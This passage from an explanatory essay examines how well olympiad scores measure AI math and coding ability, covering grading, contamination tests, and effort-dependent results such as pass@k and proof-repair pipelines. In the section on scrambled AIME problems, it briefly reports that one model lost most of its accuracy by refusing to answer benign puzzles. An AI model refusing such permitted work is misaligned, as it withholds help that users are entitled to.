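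Independence fails when several problems depend on the same thing. A model that is poor at spatial reasoning may fail two geometry problems together, and an exam that suits machines raises its chances on all six problems. Even the wording of the instructions can affect all six. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks*, their account of running MathArena, that Gemini 3 Flash scored far below Google's own figures until they removed the phrase "think step by step" from the prompt. When results are linked in this way, six problems give less information than six independent trials, and very high or very low totals are more common than the formula predicts.

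### When every leading system scores 42

By 2026 several systems had earned full marks at the IMO, but a perfect score distinguishes between strong systems even less well than a gold medal distinguishes between moderate ones. A system that solves 95% of IMO problems gets all six right 74% of the time, and one that solves 99% gets all six right 94% of the time. On a hundred new problems the first would fail about five and the second about one, but on a single olympiad paper they usually tie.

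When systems tie at the maximum score of 42, experts also have no failures to study, and they learned a good deal from earlier ones. In 2025, neither of the two leading systems solved Problem 6, which showed a limit they shared. Readers can still study how a system reached a perfect score, but they cannot tell where its ability ends, and even a much better model cannot score higher.

Weaker and cheaper models still get a range of scores below the top. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports a test by Cline, a maker of AI coding tools, on the 2026 problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 out of 42, enough for gold. The run cost about 12 cents, roughly 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. The 12-point gap between that score and a perfect one is still meaningful, although both earn gold.

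Programming has reached the same point. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking of models on informatics olympiad problems, showed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 100% on 19 November 2026. In mathematics contests marked on final answers, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament. They have since retired their contest benchmarks and moved to questions from new research papers, because of both saturation and worries about contamination. They think the old final-answer contests are still useful mainly for testing smaller models and new research methods. They also warn that proof contests are too short to rank models reliably and should be used only to track the field's overall progress.

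### Right answers and right proofs

A comparison from 2025 shows that models' results depend heavily on whether markers check only the final answer or read the whole proof. By early that year, the leading models performed about as well as top students on final-answer contests such as the AIME. The best students on the AIME go on to the USAMO, which requires proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the new USAMO problems within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them.

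They eventually tested eleven models, and each attempted every problem four times. Each of the four judges had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked the solutions to each problem, after practising on the previous year's problems. The USAMO does not publish official marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own from solutions they had checked.

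The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged only 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0. Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. The top four models were added to the study after the first round of marking, when the judges no longer worked fully blind. This is a weakness in the design, but knowing a model's name could hardly have raised its average from two points to ten.

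The judges also recorded the first serious fault in each failed solution. The most common was faulty logic, such as an unjustified leap or a crucial step that the model dismissed as trivial. Other solutions rested on an unproved assumption or on a strategy that could never work. Most models rarely made calculation errors. In many solutions, the model checked a few small cases, found a pattern and claimed that it always held. This method is worth almost nothing in a proof, though it often succeeds in a contest like the AIME, where a correct guess earns full marks.

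Some faults seemed to come from training. Developers often train models on problems with a single checkable answer, which the model has to put in a box. On problem 5, which asks for all the integers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies but then boxed only 2.

Petrov and colleagues also found that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. This matters for the calculation above because repeated attempts at one problem are not independent evidence, and four failures may all come from the same mistake. Six problems were enough to separate the four leading models from most of the rest, but not to rank the models within either group.

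They concluded that language models were far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, and that existing training methods might not be enough to get them there. Their marking of the solutions has held up better than their forecast. Burnham had written in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what these problems require and might need only minor improvements. Four months later, systems from two companies each wrote complete proofs for five IMO problems.

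MathArena repeated the exercise on the USAMO of March 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% (40 of 42 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, and the later GPT-5.5 reached 98.2%. The problems were different in 2026, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible difference in difficulty would explain a rise from 30% to 95%.

The marking had changed as well. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues had tried using models as judges and found them hopelessly generous. The human judges gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. For 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues built a more careful procedure:

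1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and people revised most of them heavily.
2. The same model rewrote every proof in a standard format, so that style would reveal less about its source.
3. Three models from different companies marked each proof. If their marks were close, the lowest one stood. If not, each judge saw all three assessments and marked again.
4. People then reviewed every solution, with the judges' explanations in front of them.

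Human review changed very few marks, but the reviewers had already seen the judging models' reasons, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent markings would be. On the two geometry problems, a third of the exam, many proofs ran to pages of algebra. The reviewers assumed that the three judges between them had found every error, so a mistake that all three missed would have gone uncorrected. Taking the lowest of the three marks did help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given its own solutions 85.7% instead of 74.4%.

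A result from another contest, the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, makes the high scores easier to believe. Its official jury marked AI solutions to the 2025 paper using the same marking schemes as for the students' work. The jury knew the solutions came from AI but not which system wrote them. A DeepSeek model with added software for checking and revising proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three students.

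In 2025, nine of the 44 attempts at the USAMO's geometry problem were correct, and all of them relied on calculation instead of a geometric idea. Petrov and colleagues doubted that calculation would work on harder problems. In 2026 many models still relied on calculation in geometry, yet the best of them lost almost no marks on the whole exam.

The judges found differences in how readable the proofs were, which marks barely measure. They thought GPT-5.4's proofs were the clearest, with well-organised claims and lemmas. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 often left out important details, and the Chinese model GLM 5 buried its arguments in long paragraphs. These are partly matters of taste, but to someone who wants to use or check a proof, they can matter as much as the last two points of its score.

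### Medallists read the programs

You can learn even less from a programming contest score about how the solver reached the solution. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked olympiad medallists to provide that information. They collected 584 problems from the ICPC, the IOI and Codeforces, a website that runs frequent programming contests and rates the entrants. To limit contamination, they saved each problem during the contest, before solutions appeared online.

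The medallists labelled every problem by topic and by what makes it hard. Knowledge-heavy problems are much easier for someone who has the right technique ready, perhaps as a long piece of prepared code. Logic-heavy problems need a careful step-by-step derivation. Observation-heavy problems depend on noticing something, after which the program is short.

In one example of the last kind, Alice and Bob start with a row of red and blue cells and take turns repainting a neighbouring pair. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and whoever cannot move loses. The row can have half a million cells, far too many to try every line of play. The solver has to notice that the player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the colours are equal in number, only the stretches where they alternate matter, and their values eventually repeat every 34 cells. Someone who notices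 all this can write the program in under twenty lines.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the problems by their Codeforces difficulty rating. A person whose own rating equals the problem's has an even chance of solving it. Easy problems go up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000, and hard ones lie above that. The strongest models of spring 2025 got one attempt at each problem and could not run their code:

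| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |

The column of zeros is striking, but it is less damning than it looks. In the usual rating formula, a contestant rated $r$ solves a problem rated $d$ with probability

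$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

A person rated 2116 would therefore have about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less on anything harder. People at the best model's level would also have scored close to zero. The zeros show that the models were well below the human elite, contrary to what some companies had claimed, but they are not evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

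Human contestants performed fairly evenly across topics, while the models' performance varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best of the models, performed above grandmaster level, one of the top human ranks on Codeforces, in combinatorics, dynamic programming and a data structure called the segment tree. On game theory and other observation-heavy topics, most models rated below 1500. They also did poorly on problems that require splitting the argument into many cases. A model may therefore have different strengths from a person with the same overall rating, even though two people with the same rating probably have similar strengths.

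Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' high scores largely to precise coding and the use of tools, "not superior reasoning". Their own results make that hard to accept in full, because the models also do well on combinatorics and dynamic programming, which they class as logic-heavy. They suggest that memorised patterns help there too, which may be true, but the topic labels alone are not enough to establish it.

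The medallists then went through 125 failed programs by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings, line by line. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the basic idea of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. Because the comparison covers only failed programs, it shows what kinds of mistakes each solver makes, not how often. If a model rarely makes coding errors, faulty ideas will account for a larger share of its failures even if it has no more of them than a person does. The model's programs also failed on the examples printed in the problem statement 45 more times than the human ones, mostly because the people could run their programs before submitting them and the model couldn't.

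When Zheng and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (pass@10), o4-mini's rating at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved none of the hard problems. Topics that gained most included game theory, greedy algorithms and problems with many cases. Zheng and colleagues point out that a solver can often guess the key fact in such problems without proving it. If so, a contest that allows many submissions rewards guessing on the problems that best test insight in people.

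Newer models score much higher on this scale. The Decoder reported that by early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,887, compared with 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,393 for GPT-5.2. By the same formula, a contestant rated 2,887 would solve about a third of problems rated 3,000, so the scores of zero from 2025 no longer describe the best systems. In September 2026 Ficek and colleagues tested two downloadable models with a single attempt per problem and measured GLM 5.2 at 83.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 78.2%.

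Those percentages depend on which difficulty levels they include. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on another Nvidia model, gives results only for easy and medium problems, from two quarterly sets of 166 and 167. A model could do very well on that selection without being able to solve any hard problems. A higher overall rating also doesn't show that the lopsidedness has gone. To find out, someone would have to break down the newer models' results by the medallists' labels, as Zheng and colleagues did for the 2025 models.

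## Tests for contamination: new, altered and little-known problems

Zheng and colleagues suspected that memorised patterns explained part of the models' success at programming contests. The same suspicion applies to any contest score, because a score measures skill only if the problems were unfamiliar to the system. Problems can be familiar in three ways, all of which people tend to call contamination.

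The training data may contain the exact problem, often with its solution, so a model can earn full marks by recall. If it does, even the narrow reading fails, because the model repeated a solution instead of finding one, and the two wider readings fail too.

The training data may instead contain a close relative of the problem, such as the same problem with different numbers or an older one that can be solved with the same trick. The system still had to adapt the method, so it is fair to say that it solved the problem. Whether its score can be read as a measure of skill depends on the problems in the next exam. If next year's problems have as many close relatives in the data, this year's score predicts next year's quite well, but it overstates how well the system would do on a problem unlike any in the data.

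Developers can also train a model on thousands of olympiad problems without including any from the test. The model's score still supports the narrow and skill readings, just as a coached student's medal still counts. It is weaker evidence for the general reading, because practice on olympiad problems may improve little besides olympiad scores.

### Close relatives in the training data

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it for problems similar to those in a test. The language model Olmo 3, however, has open training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of its later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest for items that share a test problem's logic but not its wording. They found at least one for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. Developers' usual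 filters look mainly for matching text and miss nearly all such pairs of test problem and training item. The best single filter would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs, and all the filters together 10.9%.

The 76% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a language model did most of the judging and also counted training items that posed a more general problem or supplied the key insight. Contest programmers reuse a stock of algorithms, so by that standard a decent textbook would count as contamination for many Codeforces problems.

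Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on rewritten test questions affects scores. They gave a small model extra training on rewritten versions of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to at least 85%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of the training. Accuracy stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing on them. In a second experiment, they mixed rewritten questions into the training data at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about four rewrites of each question per 10,000 examples. Three models still scored 10 or 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after training without the rewrites.

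Results on other tests were less clear. Training on rewritten logic puzzles barely helped, while training on rewritten programming exercises also raised scores on a different programming test, as real learning would. None of these training experiments used contest problems. They show that scores can rise across a whole type of test, including on unseen questions, without a clear gain on related tests. How often this happens with olympiads is unknown.

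Even exact copies of test questions in the training data do not always raise a score. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two matched versions of the model, one trained with test material removed and one with it left in. It reports that removal cut some scores substantially, including those on a reading test called DROP, while scores on a set of programming problems stayed close to zero either way. The clean-up for DROP also removed more than 60,000 training examples, so part of the fall may come from having less practice material rather than from losing the answers.

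### New problems

The simplest defence is to use problems that did not exist during training. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *MathArena*, testing more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Four contests marked on final answers supplied 130 of the problems, and each model answered each of these four times. The rest came from the USAMO, the IMO and Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The team usually ran its tests within hours or days of a contest, too soon for a developer to have retrained a model on it.

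GPT-5 had the best average on the four final-answer contests, at 91.3%, with Grok 4 close behind. Students in the top 1% scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on the Harvard-MIT tournament. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out after these contests, so the problems were no longer strictly new for them. MathArena flags such results on its leaderboard.

The comparison between years is more informative. Balunovic and colleagues plotted each model's score on the 2024 test against its score on the 2025 test, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches the top 5% of students on one test should roughly match the top 5% on the other. On the AIME, most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 test than this rule predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the less famous Harvard-MIT tournament.

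This adjustment uses difficulty for people, and the 2024 AIME may have been easier for models than that suggests. That could explain a gap shared by most models, but not one model's 60-point gap, since all the models were tested on the same two papers. Contamination fits the whole pattern better. The high scores on the 2025 papers also show that contamination inflated the models' results but did not fully account for them.

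A new contest can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 questions and found similar versions of eight of the 30 from the AIME and one of the 30 from the Harvard-MIT tournament. Most of these were easy and hardly affected the results.

Problems posted on forums are dated, which allows a larger but rougher test. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) found that models did worse on problems posted in 2024 than on earlier ones, and that newer problems shared less text with a widely used training set. Both trends are consistent with contamination, but the newer problems may also be harder, and forum posts lack the contestants' scores that would help show whether they are.

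Results from the 2026 IMO largely rule out the possibility that the strongest current models recalled the exact problems. The makers of AutoFyn, an AI agent, tested five models on the six problems, which were released after every model's training cutoff. Claude Fable 5 solved all six, both in AutoFyn and in Anthropic's own coding agent, according to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A different leading model checked each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. Similar problems may still have been in the training data, because the IMO's jury tries to exclude known problems but cannot know every obscure contest or article.

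### A new set every month

Dekoninck and colleagues retired MathArena's contests because of saturation and contamination, and replaced them with new questions each month from recent research papers. A language model reads the papers and extracts questions with a single checkable answer. Other automated checks filter these questions, and a person reviews those that remain. Each edition takes about $100 and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. They skipped July 2026 for lack of funding. The models being tested may run code but can't use the internet, because the answers are in public papers.

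Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4% on the August, September and October editions. But Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% in September to 45.7% in October. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so chance and a slightly harder set could account for much of that drop.

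If models were reciting published answers, they should score lower on editions released after the models were. The consistency of scores across older and newer editions is therefore good evidence that they are not reciting exact copies. It is weaker evidence that they do not rely on having seen closely similar problems, and it is no evidence on whether they rely on familiarity with this kind of problem. Both limits arise because every edition comes from the same process and asks the same type of question.

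### Altered problems

Unpublished problems rarely stay private for long, and writing new ones takes time and money. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) gives these reasons for changing the numbers in old problems instead. A model that has memorised the original answer should get the altered version wrong.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) applied the method to the AIME. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model, scored 41.5% on the 2024 originals and averaged 39.0% across the altered versions. When a problem counted only if the model got every version right, the score dropped to 23.9%. Either memorisation or inconsistent solving could explain this drop. A model that solves any one version 80% of the time will get three versions right only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), even if it has memorised nothing.

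The largest study of this kind covers the Putnam. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, took all 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five new versions of each. Four versions only rename the variables. In a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy, for instance, the radius becomes "monument" in one version and a random string of letters in another. The fifth version rewrites the problem so that the plan of the proof stays the same but the setting and the answer change. These are the scores of four of the 18 models:

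| Model | Original | Random names | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

Changing the names in a problem doesn't change the mathematics, so the five-point losses in the middle column show a real but modest weakness. The larger losses on the rewritten problems are harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of each original problem with its rewritten version, without showing it which was which. It rated 487 of the rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 equally hard. The 18 models lost an average of about 10 points on all the rewritten problems, but 3.4 points on those rated equally hard. By this estimate, most of the apparent failure to transfer a method came from the rewritten problems being harder.

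Memorised text probably explains little of what remains. Most of the older Putnam problems are available mainly in scanned books, according to Hao and colleagues, so a model is less likely to have read them word for word.

Hao and colleagues also tested a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), on a sample of 100 problems. On the 76 with valid results for both versions, its score fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. They did not repeat the difficulty check for this smaller sample, so a difference in difficulty may explain this large drop too.

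Some of the best recent models lose little accuracy when only the presentation of a problem changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. These results measure how well a model handles awkward text, but they are weak evidence about contamination, because a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can still recall a memorised answer.

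Simply rewording the problems made little difference, even to older models. *MathConstruct* (2025) found that 12 models scored nearly the same on olympiad problems after GPT-4o rewrote the statements. One model did slightly worse, but a drop of that size is unsurprising among 12 comparisons.

Edits by someone who knows a problem's weak points can lower accuracy more. In one example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts edited a problem to exploit conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answer, and the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%. This is one problem from a list of examples of such drops, so it shows that the weakness exists but not that it is common.

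A model can also pass an altered test while relying on memory. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still needs the same pattern of reasoning, so a model that learned the method from the original can apply it to the new numbers. A model whose scores hold steady after the alteration is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it may have memorised the methods.

### Little-known problems

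Researchers can also test models on old problems that few people have copied. *EEFSUVA* (Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner, 2025) collects 39 problems, mostly from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, with a few from works by the mathematician Vladimir Arnold. It leaves out geometry and includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. A chatbot failed a problem only after two wrong attempts. GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 problems (35.9%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none.

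Khatibi and colleagues compare these figures with the two models' MathArena scores on the 2025 IMO, 38% and 32%, but those scores are for proofs. On MathArena's four final-answer contests, which are closer in format, GPT-5 averaged 91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%. The fall is therefore much larger than their main comparison suggests.

The cause of this gap is unclear. Chance does not explain it, because a score of 36% on 39 problems is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 52%, far below 91%. The problems may have been harder. Khatibi and colleagues looked for ones that need an extra, unusual step, and they had no contestants' scores to show how hard students found them. Gemini's zero is also strange, given how well it did elsewhere. It would make sense if the researchers had favoured problems that models got wrong, and their account of the selection does not rule this out.

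The models may well have seen these little-known problems in training, since all of them came from the open web and nearly all were at least five years old. Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that contamination should have raised the scores. The results therefore suggest that the models were weaker on an unfamiliar style of problem, but cannot show how much of the models' success elsewhere came from memory.

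In one example from Khatibi and colleagues, a formula from a different but closely related problem misled Gemini 2.5 Pro as it worked on a game with boxes of coins. After checking some small cases, the model cited the formula in its notes as the official answer from the IMO shortlist and treated the conflict with its own results as a sign that its analysis might be wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which altered problems so that they needed harder methods, also found memorisation subtler than word-for-word recall.

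*QEDBENCH* (2026) tested the effect of obscurity more directly, using an AI search tool to look online for solutions to 272 university-level proof problems. Models' pass rates differed by only about one percentage point between problems with solutions the tool could find and those without. The search may have missed some solutions, and these are not olympiad problems. But if models had depended on copying published proofs, the gap would probably have been larger.

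### Training on the genre

None of these designs rules out heavy practice on the type of problem, and developers openly say they train their systems this way. According to Google's account, which Willison quotes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, its 2025 IMO system had a collection of past solutions, general hints, and extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google wrote that the system had "access to" the solutions. This leaves open whether it only learned from them beforehand or could also consult them during the exam, as no student may do.

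Human contestants also train on past papers. If Google's model only studied the solutions in advance, this is a good answer to anyone who calls the medal unfair, and it supports the narrow and skill readings. It gives less support to the general reading. The known link between medals and later mathematical work was found in people, nearly all of whom trained on past papers, so it already reflects a human amount of practice. A model can practise far more than a person, so the link may not hold for it.

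Nvidia's published training method illustrates that scale. To train one version of its 2026 IMO system, Moshkov and colleagues started with 15,879 difficult proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for contest mathematics. A student solving five a day would need almost nine years to finish them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, then generated about 415,000 examples of proofs, corrections and assessments of proofs. A second version learned by trial and error on 9,597 problems that the original model could solve only some of the time.

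How much did this practice help? Moshkov and colleagues compared the versions on 30 problems, 20 of them from a new set of 200 that nobody had published. Running the full search alone, the general model scored 162 points out of 210. The version trained on worked examples scored 165, and the one trained by trial and error scored 180. Even these gains may be slightly too large, because the team had used the general model's own failures to choose some of the hard problems. The extra practice clearly helped, but the general model was already strong without it. (It had probably seen plenty of contest mathematics in its ordinary training, so the comparison does not capture the whole effect of the genre.)

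Developers can practise for the monthly research questions too. Dekoninck and colleagues applied their question-making process to older papers, produced almost 6,000 questions, and trained a small model on a larger model's answers to them. On later questions, the small model's score rose by 2.8 points for final answers and by 10.6 points for telling true statements from false ones. The gain may come partly from better mathematics learned from the larger model and partly from familiarity with the format. A new edition each month keeps the answers out of the training data, but it doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

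## Experiments that vary the effort spent on a model

In July 2025, just after that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, Terence Tao warned against treating an AI system's ability as a single quantity, as if every task were either within its reach or beyond it. He wrote that what a system can do varies by "several orders of magnitude" depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results. To illustrate this, he imagined a human team whose leader bends the rules, so that the same six students go from possibly missing bronze to reliably winning gold.

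Researchers can keep a model the same while they change the time, software and number of attempts they give it, which they can't do with a student. They call this work elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a given model. Their experiments show how much a contest score can vary for the same model.

### Five tries at a problem

The simplest way to spend more effort is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

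$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails five times in a row with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so it succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time. (The chance that all five succeed, called pass^5, is about one in 400.)

Researchers do not know $p$, so they generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the pile include a correct one:

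$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose two answers out of ten are right. There are 252 ways to draw five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 78%.

Averages over many problems behave differently. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, collected 235 problems from the ICPC World Finals and the informatics olympiad (IOI) and took five answers to each from twelve models. These are the shares of problems that four of the models solved completely:

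| Model | ICPC, one try | ICPC, any of five | IOI, one try | IOI, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.2% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 29.5% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 29.5% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 14.4% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The paper attributes the gap to models having the necessary knowledge but applying it inconsistently, which can explain only part of it. If o4-mini had a 25.2% chance of solving every ICPC problem on each try, five tries would have solved about 77% of them, not 44%. Its successes must have been concentrated on some of the problems, while it had little or no chance on many others. Similarly, o4-mini solved none of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro even with ten tries.

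### Picking the right attempt

When a model is right at least once in five tries, someone still has to identify the correct answer among the five. Picking one at random brings the chance of a correct answer back down to 30%.

Entrants in programming contests can use the judging results to find out which of their programs works. At the ICPC, a team whose program fails can try again, with some penalty minutes. The IOI provides more feedback, because contestants also see their subtask scores. The IMO accepts one solution per problem and gives no marks until the exam is over, so an entrant with 32 draft proofs has to choose between them without feedback from the contest.

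Taking the best of several programs therefore fits the spirit of a programming contest, and *Humanity's Last Code Exam* did this when it compared models with past medallists. On the 2021 IOI problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best answers from five tries added up to 292 points, three more than the silver cut-off, but it fully solved only about 5% of IOI problems on a single try. The difference comes partly from the extra tries and partly from partial credit, which counts towards a medal but not towards the 5%.

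The medals are less impressive at the ICPC. By the paper's thresholds, o4-mini solved enough problems for bronze or better in three of thirteen finals (2012, 2013 and 2014), and solutions to those problems had been online for a decade. But the benchmark left out problems with missing test data, which made medals harder to win in some years. It kept only five problems from 2018, when bronze required seven. The paper also acknowledges that more attempts would have earned more medals, and that the comparison might not be entirely fair because people cannot write code as fast.

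When only the final answer counts, a tester can pick the most common answer from many attempts without needing a judge. This works if the wrong answers are scattered, but fails if most attempts make the same mistake, as happened with one of the research questions that Dekoninck and colleagues use in MathArena. The correct answer, a constant in the theory of networks, is 3/7, but 89.6% of all attempts gave 2/5 and only 10.4% were right. A single model with that success rate would have a 99.9% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 64 attempts, but a majority vote would almost always reject it.

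OpenAI published an early measurement of these effects in September 2024, when it announced its model o1. On that year's AIME problems, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when its most common answer out of 64 was used, and 93% when a scoring program trained for the purpose picked from 1,000 answers. The last method took about a thousand times as much computation as the first. Contamination may have raised all three scores, since most models of that period did suspiciously well on the 2024 AIME, but it would not easily explain the differences between the scores.

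### No medal or gold, with the same model

Proofs are harder to choose between than numbers, because two correct proofs may look nothing alike. The method of choosing mattered a great deal on the 2025 IMO. In MathArena's test, each model compared its 32 drafts in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one remained. Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 16.0 points out of 42 this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, both below the 19 points required for a bronze medal.

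Even those scores depended on the models selecting among drafts. One of the human judges looked quickly through some of the drafts and roughly estimated that without this selection the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points. The judge also noticed that some rejected drafts read more coherently than the selected ones but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models were not just picking the proof that looked best.

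Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got far more out of the same models by having them repair their proofs:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to report partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, it acts as a marker, goes through the proof step by step, and lists every error or gap.
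4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and removes objections that are themselves mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to the marking step.

The procedure accepts a proof only if it passes the marking five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults. Huang and Yang ran it repeatedly on each problem, without tools or web search. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5 it solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. (The two papers give different baselines for Grok 4, 5.0 points in one and about 9 in the other, but the gain is large either way.)

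So in the same year one could truthfully report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen well short of bronze and that it had reached gold. The pipeline that reached gold differed from the knockout in two ways. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always ran out while writing the first draft, so the pipeline's later steps gave it more tokens for reasoning. Those steps also let it correct a flawed proof, whereas the knockout could only choose among flawed proofs if all 32 drafts were wrong. In MathArena's test, GPT-5 and Gemini both averaged zero on problems 2 and 6. The pipeline solved five problems with each model, so it must have solved at least one of those two.

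Requiring a proof to pass five checks instead of one can make an accepted proof much more likely to be sound. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 draft proofs are sound, and that a check passes all the sound ones and a tenth of the others. One check lets through 50 sound proofs and 95 flawed ones, so an accepted proof is probably wrong. If the errors are independent, a flawed proof passes all five checks only once in 100,000 times, and almost every proof the system accepts is sound. But if the marker also wrongly rejects a tenth of sound proofs on each check, five checks will reject 41% of them, and the system will have to write more drafts.

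Repeated checks by the same model are not independent, though. Nvidia's models once gave a false proof full marks 24 times out of 24. Huang and Yang say their grader seldom missed a serious error, but this was their impression from long use, and they did not measure it.

Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a proof contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had released their code. MathArena's experts marked the solutions. With the pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 students. Without the pipeline, it scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. Huang and Yang describe the lower score as that of the base model alone, but Dekoninck and colleagues describe their baseline for this contest as the best of 32 attempts. If the lower score is the best of 32 attempts, the pipeline scored 37 points more than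 a method that already used much more computation than a single attempt.

This kind of pipeline does not help every model equally. Dekoninck and colleagues tried a shorter version, with at most two rounds of criticism and revision, on BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are asked to prove plausible but false statements. A model does well if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it has no proof.

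| Model | One attempt | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% |

GLM 5.1 was ahead of Step 3.5 Flash with one attempt and far behind it after revision, so which model looked better depended on the amount of effort. When the models found a fault, they mostly tried to repair the proof instead of doubting the statement, which also limited the gains. This habit serves a model well in an olympiad, where a problem that asks for a proof always has one, but a mathematician testing a new conjecture can't assume that a proof exists.

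### Getting too little out of a model

Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is, often without intending to. Researchers call this underelicitation. Dekoninck and colleagues list cases from their own work on MathArena, some of which affected their public rankings before they found the cause.

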